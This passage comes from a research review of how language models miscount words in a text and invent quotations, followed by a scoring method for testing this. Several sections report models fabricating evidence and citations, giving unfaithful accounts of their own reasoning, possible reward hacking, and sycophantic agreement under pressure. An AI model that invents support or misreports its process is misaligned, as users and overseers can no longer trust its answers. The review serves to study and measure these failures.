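| Training rewards | Training favoured answers that look supported over "I don't know". | Models invent more if their training rewarded support without checking it. |

### Lists that fit a number

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of commitment in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes/no questions, one on whether a number was prime, one on whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and one on whether a series of flights connected two cities. The flight questions are the most similar to the question about "light", because each prompt listed all twelve available flights.

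ChatGPT and GPT-4 both began with "yes" or "no" more than 95 percent of the time, before writing any reasoning. ChatGPT was right on about 40 percent of the questions and GPT-4 on 17 percent, and every wrong answer came with a justification. In one reply, GPT-4 wrote that a route existed and included a flight from city K to city G that was not on the list. When the researchers asked about that flight in a new conversation, GPT-4 answered that it did not exist. When its false claims were checked separately like this, GPT-4 rejected 87 percent of them, and ChatGPT rejected 67 percent of its own.

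These figures suggest that the models could often read the list correctly and still invent a flight to support a wrong answer. But the researchers asked the models to recheck only false claims, so a model inclined to answer "no" would also have scored well. The researchers also never changed the first word of a reply while keeping the question the same, so the same cause may have led the model to write both "yes" and the false flight.

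Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, did change the number while keeping the text the same. Six models received 123 short passages by learners of English, each with three to seven grammatical errors. Some prompts stated exactly how many errors the passage contained, and that number was either correct, two too low or two too high. The models had to list the errors and then give a total. The table shows how far the total moved between the low and the high number, which were four apart. It also shows a score from 0 to 1 for how well the listed errors matched the real ones:

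| Model | Change in total | Score, number too low | Score, number correct | Score, number too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.74 | 0.436 | 0.375 | 0.326 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.61 | 0.498 | 0.461 | 0.408 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.54 | 0.559 | 0.509 | 0.462 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.28 | 0.276 | 0.202 | 0.170 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.21 | 0.287 | 0.253 | 0.255 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.14 | 0.398 | 0.342 | 0.299 |

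The GPT and Claude models nearly always reported the number of errors given in the prompt, and their lists became less accurate as that number rose. Giving a number could also shorten a list. GPT-5.4 reported about seven errors too many when the prompt gave no number, but exactly two too many when the prompt's number was two too high.

In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only one when it was given no number. When told there were six, it listed six, including an incorrect "a" before "depression" that does not appear in the passage. Four of the other items were spaces before punctuation marks, which Yang also counts as invented. That may be too strict. Claude Haiku 4.5 listed similar spacing errors in another passage without being given a number, so the text sent to the models may have contained those spaces.

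Yang's experiment is the closest to the sequence in the example, but there the user supplied the number and presented it as a fact. As Yang points out, the models may have been following the instruction. The number hardly affected the two Gemini models' answers, though they usually reported too few errors whatever the prompt said. A model's list doesn't always match its own number either. For example, gpt-5.1 gave a count of 82 functions but listed 68.

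A model may also settle on an answer before it writes anything. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of two-choice question. They trained probes to predict the final answer from the model's internal state just before it began its written reasoning. For 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task, the probe scored a random "yes" case above a random "no" case more than 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The probes did worst on logic puzzles, where written reasoning improved the answers most.

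Cox and colleagues then pushed the model's internal state towards the wrong answer while it wrote. In some replies, the model invented a false premise to support the new answer, for example that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, it gave true premises and drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. Because the push continued throughout the reply, it may have distorted the facts directly as well as the answer. The push had little effect on a model trained to reason at length. Still, the result suggests that removing the written "five" from the example might not be enough to prevent the invented sentences.

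Errors can also accumulate within a long answer. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) examined factual answers that models wrote from memory. In the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters), a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely.

Larger models were less likely to make a first unsupported claim, but making one raised the probability of another by more than it did in smaller models. The probability of an unsupported claim after a supported one fell from 74 to 29 percent over the same range of sizes. The ratios imply that the probability after an unsupported claim also fell, from about 80 to 50 percent. Chakrabarti's conclusion that larger models are less reliable therefore applies only to the relative effect of an earlier error.

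### Explanations that leave out how the number arose

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which a model's explanation did not match its computation. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without written steps. One internal path estimated the rough size of the sum, another computed its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When they asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain addition from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own internal method for doing it.

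When Claude was asked for the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. If the prompt suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that led to it. Finding no sign of a calculation is weaker evidence than tracing the addition, because the method captures only a fraction of what happens inside the model.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what produced the answer. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the answer must, among other things, depend on the stated steps, and the steps must include every important influence. A list written after the number can't meet the first condition. In the example, the model wrote "five" before the list, so the written list could not have produced that answer even if all five sentences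 were genuine.

Barez and colleagues also review tests in which researchers put a suggested answer into the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the suggestion in only about 25 percent of the relevant cases, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 percent. Barez and colleagues note that other researchers have warned that such tests can exaggerate the problem.

A model's explanation can still contain some information about how it reached its answer. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment on models trained to give certain weights to the features of a choice. The weights the models reported correlated at about 0.5 with the weights behind their actual choices, and further training on accurate reports raised the correlation to about 0.75. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could identify which change to a text would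 alter their own decision. Larger models were right more often, but the paper warns against treating such answers as direct access to a model's reasoning.

There is some direct evidence that models use separate processes to state a count and to list the items counted. The models that Shan and colleagues examined drew on many records at once when they answered directly, but looked up one record at a time when they wrote a list. Separate processes would explain why a list and its total can disagree, but not why a list would have exactly as many items as a wrong total, which requires one to influence the other.

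### How copying can drift into new text

A model copies from its input partly through induction heads. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the mechanism needs two attention heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer records, at each position, which token came just before. The later head then finds a position where the preceding token matches the current one, and raises the score of the token at that position. If a text mentions Michael Jordan, this makes "Jordan" more likely the next time "Michael" appears, although "Jackson" is also a familiar continuation.

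A single matching word is often not enough to keep the model in the right sentence. In the constructed passage, " light" comes before "came on" in one sentence and before "followed and the door opened" in another. A model that switched between them could write:

> Upstairs, a second light followed and the door opened.

This sentence does not occur in the passage, although every pair of neighbouring words in it does. Longer matches reduce the risk, because only one sentence contains "a second light".

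Several studies have tested parts of this mechanism. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in eight small open models. Switching off the strongest one impaired copying, but switching off the multi-layer perceptron in the same layer could impair it even more, so attention is not the only part involved. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gave models with 1.7 billion parameters a sequence of random tokens twice. Ordinary models became worse at predicting the second copy as the distance between the copies grew. This suggests that small models may find it harder to quote from the start of a long text, although prose is easier to guess from context than random tokens.

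A model can also reproduce the meaning of a sentence without its wording. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment that separated two routes through a model by switching off parts of it. One route copied text word for word, and the other carried meaning across paraphrase and translation. If a model relies mainly on the second route while writing a quotation, it may put an accurate paraphrase in quotation marks. This could explain quotations such as GPT-5.4's altered versions of what parents had said, though nobody has traced those to either route.

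Copying errors explain altered and joined sentences well, but they are a weaker explanation for "She could see a light under the door", which shares hardly any wording with the passage. The model never started copying a genuine sentence there, so it could not have made a mistake partway through one. Something else must have made another list item more likely than the end of the list.

### Training that rewards an answer over "I don't know"

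In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked language models how many D's are in "DEEPSEEK", telling them to answer only if they knew. The correct answer is one. DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in each of ten attempts, and Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed, with answers as high as seven. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled out the word and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues therefore attribute the error mainly to the model being poorly suited to the task, and only partly to unfamiliar questions.

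"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves that, under certain conditions, the rate at which a model generates errors is at least about twice its error rate when sorting valid statements from invalid ones. The paper's examples include the valid statement "There are 2 D's in LADDER" and the invalid statement "There are 3 L's in SPELL". The result applies to models after pretraining, whose probabilities tend to match how often they are right. A model could still avoid inventing answers by always replying "I don't know".

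Kalai and colleagues argue that tests discourage this reply. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can then only help. In nine of the ten popular tests they examined, an admission of uncertainty earned no credit. They propose telling the model that a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a stated confidence threshold. If the model is right with probability $p$, its expected score for answering is

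$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

A guess has an average score above zero only if its chance of being right, $p$, is greater than the threshold, $t$. Suppose a model's best guess for how many times "light" occurs has a 50 percent chance of being right. Under ordinary scoring, the guess earns half a point on average. With a threshold of 75 percent, a wrong answer loses three points, so the guess loses one point on average and "I don't know" is the better reply.

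This argument explains why a model might guess a number, but it doesn't directly explain why the model would also invent evidence. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether training encourages invented references. Reward hacking means scoring well on an imperfect measure of success while doing worse at the real goal. A made-up reference could earn a high score from an evaluator who looks for sources but doesn't check them.

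Naboulsi registered the predictions before querying any model. The main comparison covered three series of open-weight models with 8, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each series had a base version and three later versions: one trained on example answers, one trained further on preferences between answers, and a final release, which in two of the series had also gone through reinforcement learning. All twelve models answered 900 questions about law, science and medicine from memory, with four different prompts. The table gives estimated percentages of answers that contained at least one fabricated reference:

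| Models | Question only | At least two references requested |
|---|---|---|
| Base versions | 9.0 | 0.8 |
| Later versions | 34.2 | 73.7 |

Asking for references made a large difference to the later versions. Asking for a long answer without mentioning references gave only about 45 percent, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. The low figures for the base versions are harder to interpret because only 5 to 21 percent of their answers contained a reference, compared with 76 to 84 percent for the final releases. Another base model, Qwen2.5-72B, which Naboulsi added later, did fabricate more when asked for references.

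The evidence that rewards caused the fabrication is weaker. Naboulsi predicted that training would increase fabrication most for questions about obscure but real publications, where a model is likely to present a guess as fact, but it did not. Most of the increase appeared after training on example answers, before the models were trained on preferences or by reinforcement. The models may have learned from those examples that a good answer includes references, but not learned to check that the references exist.

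Naboulsi also built a simple scoring model that used only surface features of the references. It scored the final release higher than the base version in 86 percent of pairs, mostly because the final release cited more. Nearly all pairs with the same number of references in both answers were ties. This shows that a careless evaluator could reward fabrication, but not that the developers' evaluators did so.

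The absolute rates are also uncertain, because the automatic check agreed with Naboulsi's labels only 72 percent of the time in a sample chosen to include many fabrications. Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven", because ordinary instruction-following could produce the same pattern. Asking for every sentence with "light" may have a similar effect, but the study did not test quotations from a supplied text.

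Training can also teach a model to decline. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has a circuit that by default makes it say it lacks the information. Features that respond to familiar names switch this circuit off. When the researchers artificially activated these features, Claude said that Michael Batkin, an unknown person, plays chess. The same failure can occur without intervention if Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. A question about a passage in the input might similarly suppress the default, because the topic is familiar even if the model doesn't know the count, but this is speculation.

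### Why a wrong count sounds certain

The model's uncertainty about a number usually disappears when the software picks a token. With the earlier probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent for "five", "four" and "three", the reader still sees only "five". A common measure of this uncertainty is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th possible next token. The entropy is 1.03 in this example, but would be 0.11 if the three probabilities were 98, 1 and 1 percent. After "five", the next word is probably "times" whether or not the count is right, so the entropy falls again. Chakrabarti measured a similar fall in factual answers. Entropy rose when a model began an unsupported claim, then lost half of that rise within one token. The model's disagreement with a stronger model fell more slowly, taking three to five tokens to halve.

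A model can assign a high probability to a wrong count, as Qwen2.5-32B did for a list of 11 items. Training can also weaken the link between probability and accuracy. Kalai and colleagues reproduce results showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after pretraining but less well after reinforcement learning.

A model's internal states may contain information that its output does not. Naboulsi trained a probe on the internal states of Tülu 3 8B, one of the models in the citation study, to separate fabricated references from real ones. Given one fabricated and one real reference from new questions, the probe correctly identified which was which 89 percent of the time. A probe trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance, so a detector for one kind of error may not work for another. A probe for invented quotations would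 probably need its own training data.

Asking a model how confident it is does little to help identify fabricated citations. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) tested models on questions about Saudi and European data protection law. Their average stated confidence was 0.91 for fabricated citations and 0.95 for correct responses. Many of the wrong citations to the Saudi law were also plausible. On answerable questions, 40 percent of them were within three articles of the correct one.

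How often a model guesses depends on the model and the request. In the audit of missing references by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always answered. In Naboulsi's experiment, the share of answers with any reference fell from 68 to 32 percent when a prompt told the models that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing. But the models that Kalai and colleagues tested still guessed the number of D's when the prompt included a brief "if you know".

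### What happens when the user objects

When a user objects, the objection and the earlier answer both become part of the model's input. The model may then check the passage again, or it may write whatever best fits the objection, as Leo did when it added a user's corrections to an invented line from *Wuthering Heights*.

*Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, from the Rochester Institute of Technology, describes a larger test of such pressure. Researchers asked five chatbots more than 40,000 questions about popular films and novels. In one test, they asked about a scene referring to Hitler in films that had no such scene. Some chatbots agreed that the scene existed and described it, often with accurate historical details. When the researchers pressed again, agreement rose by 28 percent. Across the study, Gemini and DeepSeek accepted falsehoods nearly half the time,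 ChatGPT and Grok did so less often, and Claude was the most resistant.

A user's opinion may influence the answer even when the model doesn't copy the user's words. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found ten attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that carry a user's opinion into the answer. None of them is an induction head, and they have this effect even when the opinion shares no tokens with the answer it implies. A user who doubts that "light" occurs three times could therefore push a model away from a correct count without naming another number.

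A model can also correct itself when challenged. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a session in which Claude Fable 5 gave accurate tables of results along with three invented claims about the research, all in the same tone. The researcher noticed inconsistencies and identified the false claims by checking the original documents. Claude then wrote that it had made up the three claims and that the tables were real.

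GPT-4 rejected most of the flights it had invented when it was asked about them in a new conversation, where its earlier answer was no longer in the input. The same approach might work for quotations. The user would paste the passage and one quoted sentence into a new conversation and ask whether the sentence appears in the passage. A text search is more reliable if one is available.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

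The evidence for a chain from wrong count to invented quotations comes from different tasks:

- Researchers have measured directly that models state wrong counts.
- A number in the input can change how many items a model lists. Yang showed this with numbers from the user, so the effect of a model's own number is an inference.
- Models can invent evidence for a wrong answer although the source is in the input. The snowballing study showed this for flights, and its extension to sentences with "light" is an inference.
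- A request for support can increase fabrication. Naboulsi showed this for references from memory, so the effect on quotations from a passage is also an inference.

One experiment could test all four explanations on newly written passages in which "light" occurs three times. It would need an open-weight model, so that researchers can write the beginning of the model's reply themselves and change its training:

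| Explanation | Change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Begin the reply with "three" or with "five", then let the model write the list. | More invented sentences after "five" |
| Separate processes | Ask for the number and the list in separate conversations. | Passages with wrong numbers are no more likely to have wrong lists. |
| Copying errors | Ask the model to copy particular sentences, with no counting. | The same kinds of invented sentences, at a similar rate |
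| Training rewards | Train copies of one model with rewards that do or do not check quotations against the source. | More invented sentences when the reward doesn't check |

The effect of commitment can be expressed as a single number. If $I(k)$ is the average number of invented sentences after the reply begins with the number $k$, then

$$s = \frac{I(5) - I(3)}{2}$$

A value of 1 means the model invents one sentence for each unit the stated number is above the true count, and 0 means the stated number has no effect. Researchers would also have to record repeated sentences and genuine sentences without "light", because a model can reach five with these without inventing anything.

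Putting the same numbers in the user's message would show how much of the effect comes from following instructions. Researchers could also let the model choose its own number, then hide that number from attention while the model writes the list. If the list still had that many items, the model would have settled on the total internally, which the results of Cox and colleagues suggest is possible. If the list no longer matched, the written number would be the more likely cause of the original match.

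Another version of the experiment could use software that restricts quotations to text from the passage. The model could then no longer invent quotations, but its behaviour would still help show why it does so without the restriction. If it only makes copying errors, it should list the three sentences that contain "light" and stop. If it produces quotations to match the stated count, it should continue by repeating sentences or quoting ones without "light".

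The training comparison would be the most expensive experiment, but only it could show whether rewards cause models to invent quotations. Both copies of the model would need the same examples and the same amount of training, and could differ only in how training treats unsupported quotations. Researchers could then run the other tests on both copies, since a reward for complete-looking lists might work by making the model more likely to stick to its first number.

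## How to test counting and quoting together across model sizes

Researchers can measure how often a model miscounts and misquotes using only its replies, suitable texts and a short program, though they need access to its internals or its training to explain why it invents sentences. Designing the test is the hard part, because a careless one can reward guessing or miss invented quotations when the count is correct.

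### Texts with a known count

The tester first decides what counts as an occurrence and states that rule in the prompt, since the true count depends on it. For example, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, told models to use a given keyword exactly once in an answer, and their program counted only whole words and ignored capitalization.

The texts should be new, because a model may have memorised a published one. One way to make them is to write many sentences in two versions of equal length, one with the counted word and one without, such as "The light in the hall went out" and "The lamp in the hall went out". A program can then choose between the versions to turn one story into texts of the same length with 0, 3, 6 or 12 occurrences of the word. The program should still search each finished text for accidental occurrences. No sentence should contain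 the word twice or appear twice in the text, since one quotation could then refer to two places.

The number of occurrences and the length of the text should vary independently, because if longer texts always contain more occurrences, nobody can tell which of the two caused the errors. A grid of five counts (0, 1, 3, 6 and 12) and three lengths (250, 1,000 and 4,000 words), with 30 texts for each combination, requires 450 texts. Shan and colleagues used a similar grid and tested the same passages with thinking on and off, so neither setting had easier texts.

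A test can still contain a shortcut that its makers overlooked. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) found several in their own material in *Character Information in Language Models*. They trained probes on 16 open-weight models, and one task was to predict how often a given letter occurs in a word. To get enough high counts, they had picked longer words, because a letter rarely occurs three times in a short one. A predictor given only the word's length was right 44 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for always giving the most common answer.

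Acharya and colleagues then used equal numbers of words for every combination of length and count, but other features still predicted the count. About half of the questions with the answer "three" asked about the letter "e", so the letter alone predicted the count 46 percent of the time. The number of repeated letters in the word predicted it 59 percent of the time. Each of the three predictors fell to about the level of guessing only after the researchers balanced these features as well. The probes beat the best simple predictor in only 2 of the 16 models on the original task, but in 14 on the redesigned task.

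A test with "light" needs a similar check before it is used on any model. The tester can try to predict the true counts from the length of the text, its topic and the number of near matches such as "lightly". If the predictions are better than guessing, a model could also score well without finding the word.

### The number, the places and the wording

Each text needs at least two prompts, one that asks for the number and then the sentences, and one that asks for the sentences and then the number. When the number comes first, it may influence the list. When the sentences come first, the model can count its own list. The tester should give each prompt more than once, because some of the difference between the replies will be random.

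*Give the Model a Finger* applies this kind of control to counting objects in images, where models placed a numbered tag on each object they counted. Qwen3-VL-8B changed its total 51.5 percentage points more often when it went through the objects in the opposite order than when it repeated the same order. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the difference was 0.7 points.

The wording of the request can matter as much as its order. Zhan and colleagues gave models 100 short writing tasks with a required number of words, and varied only the sentence that stated the requirement. Across eleven models, 49.5 percent of the answers had the right length after "Answer using exactly N words", but only 28.9 percent after "Avoid using any number of words other than N". A positive sentence could also lower the success rate, which fell from 54.9 to 36.7 percent across nine models when the number came at the end.

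The keyword task gave similar results. With a positive instruction, six models used the keyword exactly once in 77.4 percent of answers, but with an "avoid" instruction they did so in 44.3 percent. In most failures under the "avoid" wording, the models left the keyword out.

Wording also changed how the models ranked. When the instruction was "Use no word count except N", 24.1 percent of the pairs of models swapped places compared with the positive wording, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first to fifth. Ambiguity probably doesn't explain this, since five human readers all took another of the weak wordings to require exactly N words. These tasks asked models to write a given number of words, so the effect on counting words in a supplied text may be smaller or larger. A test that uses three or more natural phrasings and reports the average and worst results would measure that effect.

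The format of the answer can cause apparent miscounts too. When Dai and Fan asked for counts as four separate digits, three locally run models wrote "0 0 0 11" for eleven. A scoring program has to record such replies as format errors to keep them separate from wrong counts.

The test record should include:

- the exact model version and the date
- the thinking or effort setting, the temperature if the tester can set it, and the limit on output tokens
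- any system prompt, and whether the question came before or after the text
- whether the model could run code, and whether it did
- the complete reply, including any refusal or cut-off answer

The model version needs particular care because providers change what they offer. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing the questions for *Humanity's First Exam*, but left it out of the evaluation because Google was by then sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Results with and without code should also stay separate, since the two conditions test different abilities.

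### Scoring one reply

Let $T$ be the true number of occurrences, $S$ the number the model states and $L$ the number of quotations it lists. Each quotation belongs to one of four groups:

- $D$ quotations show a real occurrence that the list has not shown before.
- $R$ quotations repeat an earlier one.
- $W$ quotations are in the text but do not contain the target word.
- $A$ quotations are absent from the text.

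A program can sort the quotations by searching the text, with a matching rule for capitals, spaces and punctuation that the tester has fixed in advance. The main scores are:

$$\text{count error} = S - T, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{D}{L}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{D}{T}, \qquad \text{invention rate} = \frac{A}{L}$$

Precision is the share of the list that is correct and new, and recall is the share of the real occurrences that the list contains. Count–list agreement means that $S$ equals $L$.

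Suppose a text contains "light" 12 times. The model answers 15 and gives 15 quotations, so count–list agreement is perfect. Nine of the quotations show different real occurrences, two are repeats and four are not in the text. The count error is +3, precision is 9/15 or 60 percent, recall is 9/12 or 75 percent, and the invention rate is 4/15 or about 27 percent.

The error of three is the result of nine mistakes that partly cancel out. The model missed three occurrences, which lowers the total, and added six items that should not be there. In general,

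$$S - T = (S - L) + (R + W + A) - (T - D)$$

The first bracket is the mismatch between the number and the list, the second contains the wrong items, and the third contains the missed occurrences. In the example, this gives 0 + 6 − 3 = 3.

Any one score can look good in a useless reply. The table compares the example with four other invented replies about the same text, which has 40 sentences:

| Reply | Count error | Precision | Recall | Invention rate | Number matches list |
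|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 15; lists 9 real places, 2 repeats, 4 inventions | +3 | 60% | 75% | 27% | yes |
| Says 12; lists 6 real places, 6 inventions | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | yes |
| Says 12; lists 1 real place | 0 | 100% | 8% | 0% | no |
| Says 12; lists the same real place 12 times | 0 | 8% | 8% | 0% | yes |
| Says 40; lists every sentence in the text | +28 | 30% | 100% | 0% | yes |

Three of the replies give the right number but support it with bad quotations. A model can get perfect precision by quoting one sentence that clearly contains the word, and perfect recall by copying out the whole text. It can also avoid inventing quotations by repeating a real one.

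Agreement between the number and the list can be a poor measure of accuracy, though it is the most tempting one for users because they can check it without reading the text. In the image experiment, Qwen3-VL-8B's stated total matched its number of tags 95 percent of the time. But for every 100 real objects, the model put about 45 tags where there was no object and left about 47 objects untagged.

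A strict overall score counts a reply as correct only if the number is right and the list contains every occurrence once and nothing else. Testers should report the separate scores beside it to show what went wrong. They should also average the count errors without their signs, since errors of +3 and −3 would otherwise average to zero. Dai and Fan's measure, which divides the size of the error by the typical count, makes it easier to compare errors on small and large totals.

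### Empty lists, refusals and confidence

Texts without the word "light" are a useful part of the grid. The right answer for them is "none", and any quotation the model offers as an occurrence is wrong. Recall is undefined for these texts because it would require dividing by zero, so the tester can instead report how often the model lists any occurrences.

A model may also decline to give a number, which is neither a correct answer nor a miscount. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) therefore divided answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant ones in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 questions right. One gives a wrong number for the other 40, while the other gives 10 wrong numbers and declines 30 times. Their accuracy is the same, but the first model miscounted on every question it didn't get right, and the second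 on only a quarter of them. A tester should still report accuracy, because a model that declined every question would have no miscounts but also no correct answers.

To test whether a confident tone means anything, the prompt can ask for the probability that the stated number is exactly right. The Brier score compares these probabilities with the results:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

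Here $p_i$ is the stated probability for answer $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. A model that is right 60 percent of the time but always states 90 percent scores 0.33. If it always stated 60 percent, it would score 0.24. The model's confidence in the count does not cover the quotations, so the tester has to ask for its confidence in those separately.

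A model can get a good Brier score even when most of its answers are wrong. A model that is right 5 percent of the time and always states 5 percent scores about 0.05, far better than either of the others. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) reports that a small Qwen3 model's Brier score generally improved during training on mathematics problems, but its accuracy on one set of competition problems peaked early and then fell.

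### How many trials are enough

If a model makes no errors in $n$ independent trials, its true error rate may still be as high as about $3/n$. The rule comes from asking which error rate $r$ would produce a perfect run only 5 percent of the time:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Thirty perfect replies are therefore compatible with an error rate as high as about 10 percent, and 300 with one as high as about 1 percent. In the clinical test by Zhang and colleagues, none of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 682 quotations failed the text search, which suggests an error rate of at most about 0.4 percent. But those quotations came from answers to 222 questions, and quotations in the same answer may succeed or fail together. Counting answers instead gives a more cautious estimate, that at most about 1.4 percent of answers contain a failed quotation.

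Ten replies about one text provide little evidence of how a model performs on other texts. A good test uses many texts to estimate how often the model fails, and collects several replies about each to find out whether it fails on the same texts every time.

*Humanity's First Exam* separates these two sources of error. It has 544 prompts in 136 groups of four, in which each group tests one simple skill with small changes of wording, names or layout. Kelly and colleagues ran every prompt six times on 18 models, without tools. If $c$ of $n$ replies are correct, the estimated chance that $k$ replies to the same prompt are all correct is

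$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

A model that gets five of six replies right has a single-try score of 83 percent, but its chance of getting four out of four right is only 5/15, or 33 percent. Multiplying these chances for the four prompts in a group gives the strictest score, which requires 16 correct replies. The table shows both scores in percent, with the strict score also given for arithmetic, sorting, following rules and similar tasks, which are the closest to counting words:

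| Model | Single try | All 16 correct | All 16 correct, arithmetic and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 98.3 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 83.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 | 75.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6 | 41.6 | 70.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 25.6 | 30.0 |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 differ by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points under the strict standard of 16 correct replies. If Gemini 4 Carbon's errors were spread evenly and at random across prompts, its single-try score of 95.6 percent would give it a 49 percent chance of getting all 16 replies right. It actually scored 80.5 percent because its errors are concentrated in certain prompts. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed every time, and the rest came from prompts it sometimes got right.

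Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that had made at least one of several models fail, and 73 percent of the wrong answers involved misreading an image, so these rates do not estimate everyday reliability. The smallest models produced most of the 132 failures on simple text procedures. In 42 of the 132, the reply worked out the right result and then gave a different final answer. Anyone scoring written counts should therefore record the number in the working separately from the number in the answer.

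### Errors by model judges

A program can check the number and search for the quotations without a second language model as a judge. A judge may be useful for deciding whether an altered quotation is a close paraphrase or invented, but its own errors matter most when invented quotations are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 quotations are invented. A judge that catches nine of them but wrongly flags 3 percent of the genuine ones will report about 39 inventions, almost four times the true number.

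Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade every reply. They then had Claude Fable 5.2 examine the failures, and it found that about 3 percent of the replies marked wrong might be right or defensible. The check covered only failed prompts, so it could not show how often Gemini had accepted wrong answers on prompts that a model seemed to get right every time.

Finer judgements vary more between judges. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon named the same cause for 84 percent of the failures, but one classed 40 percent as near misses and the other 32 percent. Before relying on a judge, testers should have people label a random sample of both accepted and rejected replies, and report how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects. Using a judge from a different developer than the tested model also reduces the risk that the judge favours its own model family.

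### Comparing models of different sizes

Comparing a small model from one developer with a large one from another gives little evidence about the effect of size. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* treats a training family as models that share their pretraining lineage, tokenizer, chat template and later training. The safest comparison uses several sizes from one such family and generation, with the same prompts, thinking setting and tool access. Even then, size may not be the only difference, because the developer may have trained the small model on the large one's outputs.

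Compression can also distort the comparison. People often store the parameters of large models less precisely to save memory, for example using 4 bits per parameter instead of 16. A compressed 70-billion-parameter model and an uncompressed 8-billion-parameter model therefore differ in precision as well as size. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, so the tester should record both the total number of parameters and the number used per token.

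Developers don't publish the sizes of many commercial models, and names such as Haiku, Sonnet and Opus indicate product tiers. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.6 percent on the strict standard and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.0 percent, a difference well within the margin of error. Safety refusals alone lowered Opus's score by 4.4 points. The effort setting mattered far more than the tier, since Sonnet scored only 35.3 percent at low effort.

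The test also has to be hard enough for the largest model and easy enough for the smallest. In *The Position Curse* (2026), Qwen3.5 models counted items in lists of up to 20 with 78 percent accuracy at 2 billion parameters, 96 percent at 4 billion and 100 percent at 9 billion. Lists of this length can't reveal differences above 9 billion. In *List Counting Failures*, the older Qwen2.5-32B often miscounted shorter lists of common words. The two papers used different prompts, but their results fit the view that training can matter more than size.

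Larger models usually count better, but the evidence on invented answers is more mixed. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests whether models admit that they don't know a concept that does not exist, and finds that the largest models in two families did worse than some smaller ones:

| Task | Usual effect of size | Exception or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Counting identical items (Dai and Fan) | Larger models counted further | Llama 3.1 lost count earlier with 70 billion parameters than with 8 billion |
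| Counting records in long texts (Shan and colleagues) | Larger models were more accurate | Accuracy still fell in texts of more than 20,000 tokens |
| Copying quotations (Zhang and colleagues) | The three weakest models were small | GPT-5 mini quoted correctly 99 percent of the time |
| Questions that the documents do not answer (Roig) | Family mattered more than size | Llama 3.1 invented more answers with 70 billion parameters than with 8 billion |
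| Concepts that do not exist (*PhantomBench*) | Qwen3 generally improved up to 14 billion parameters | Qwen3-32B and Llama 3-70B invented much more |

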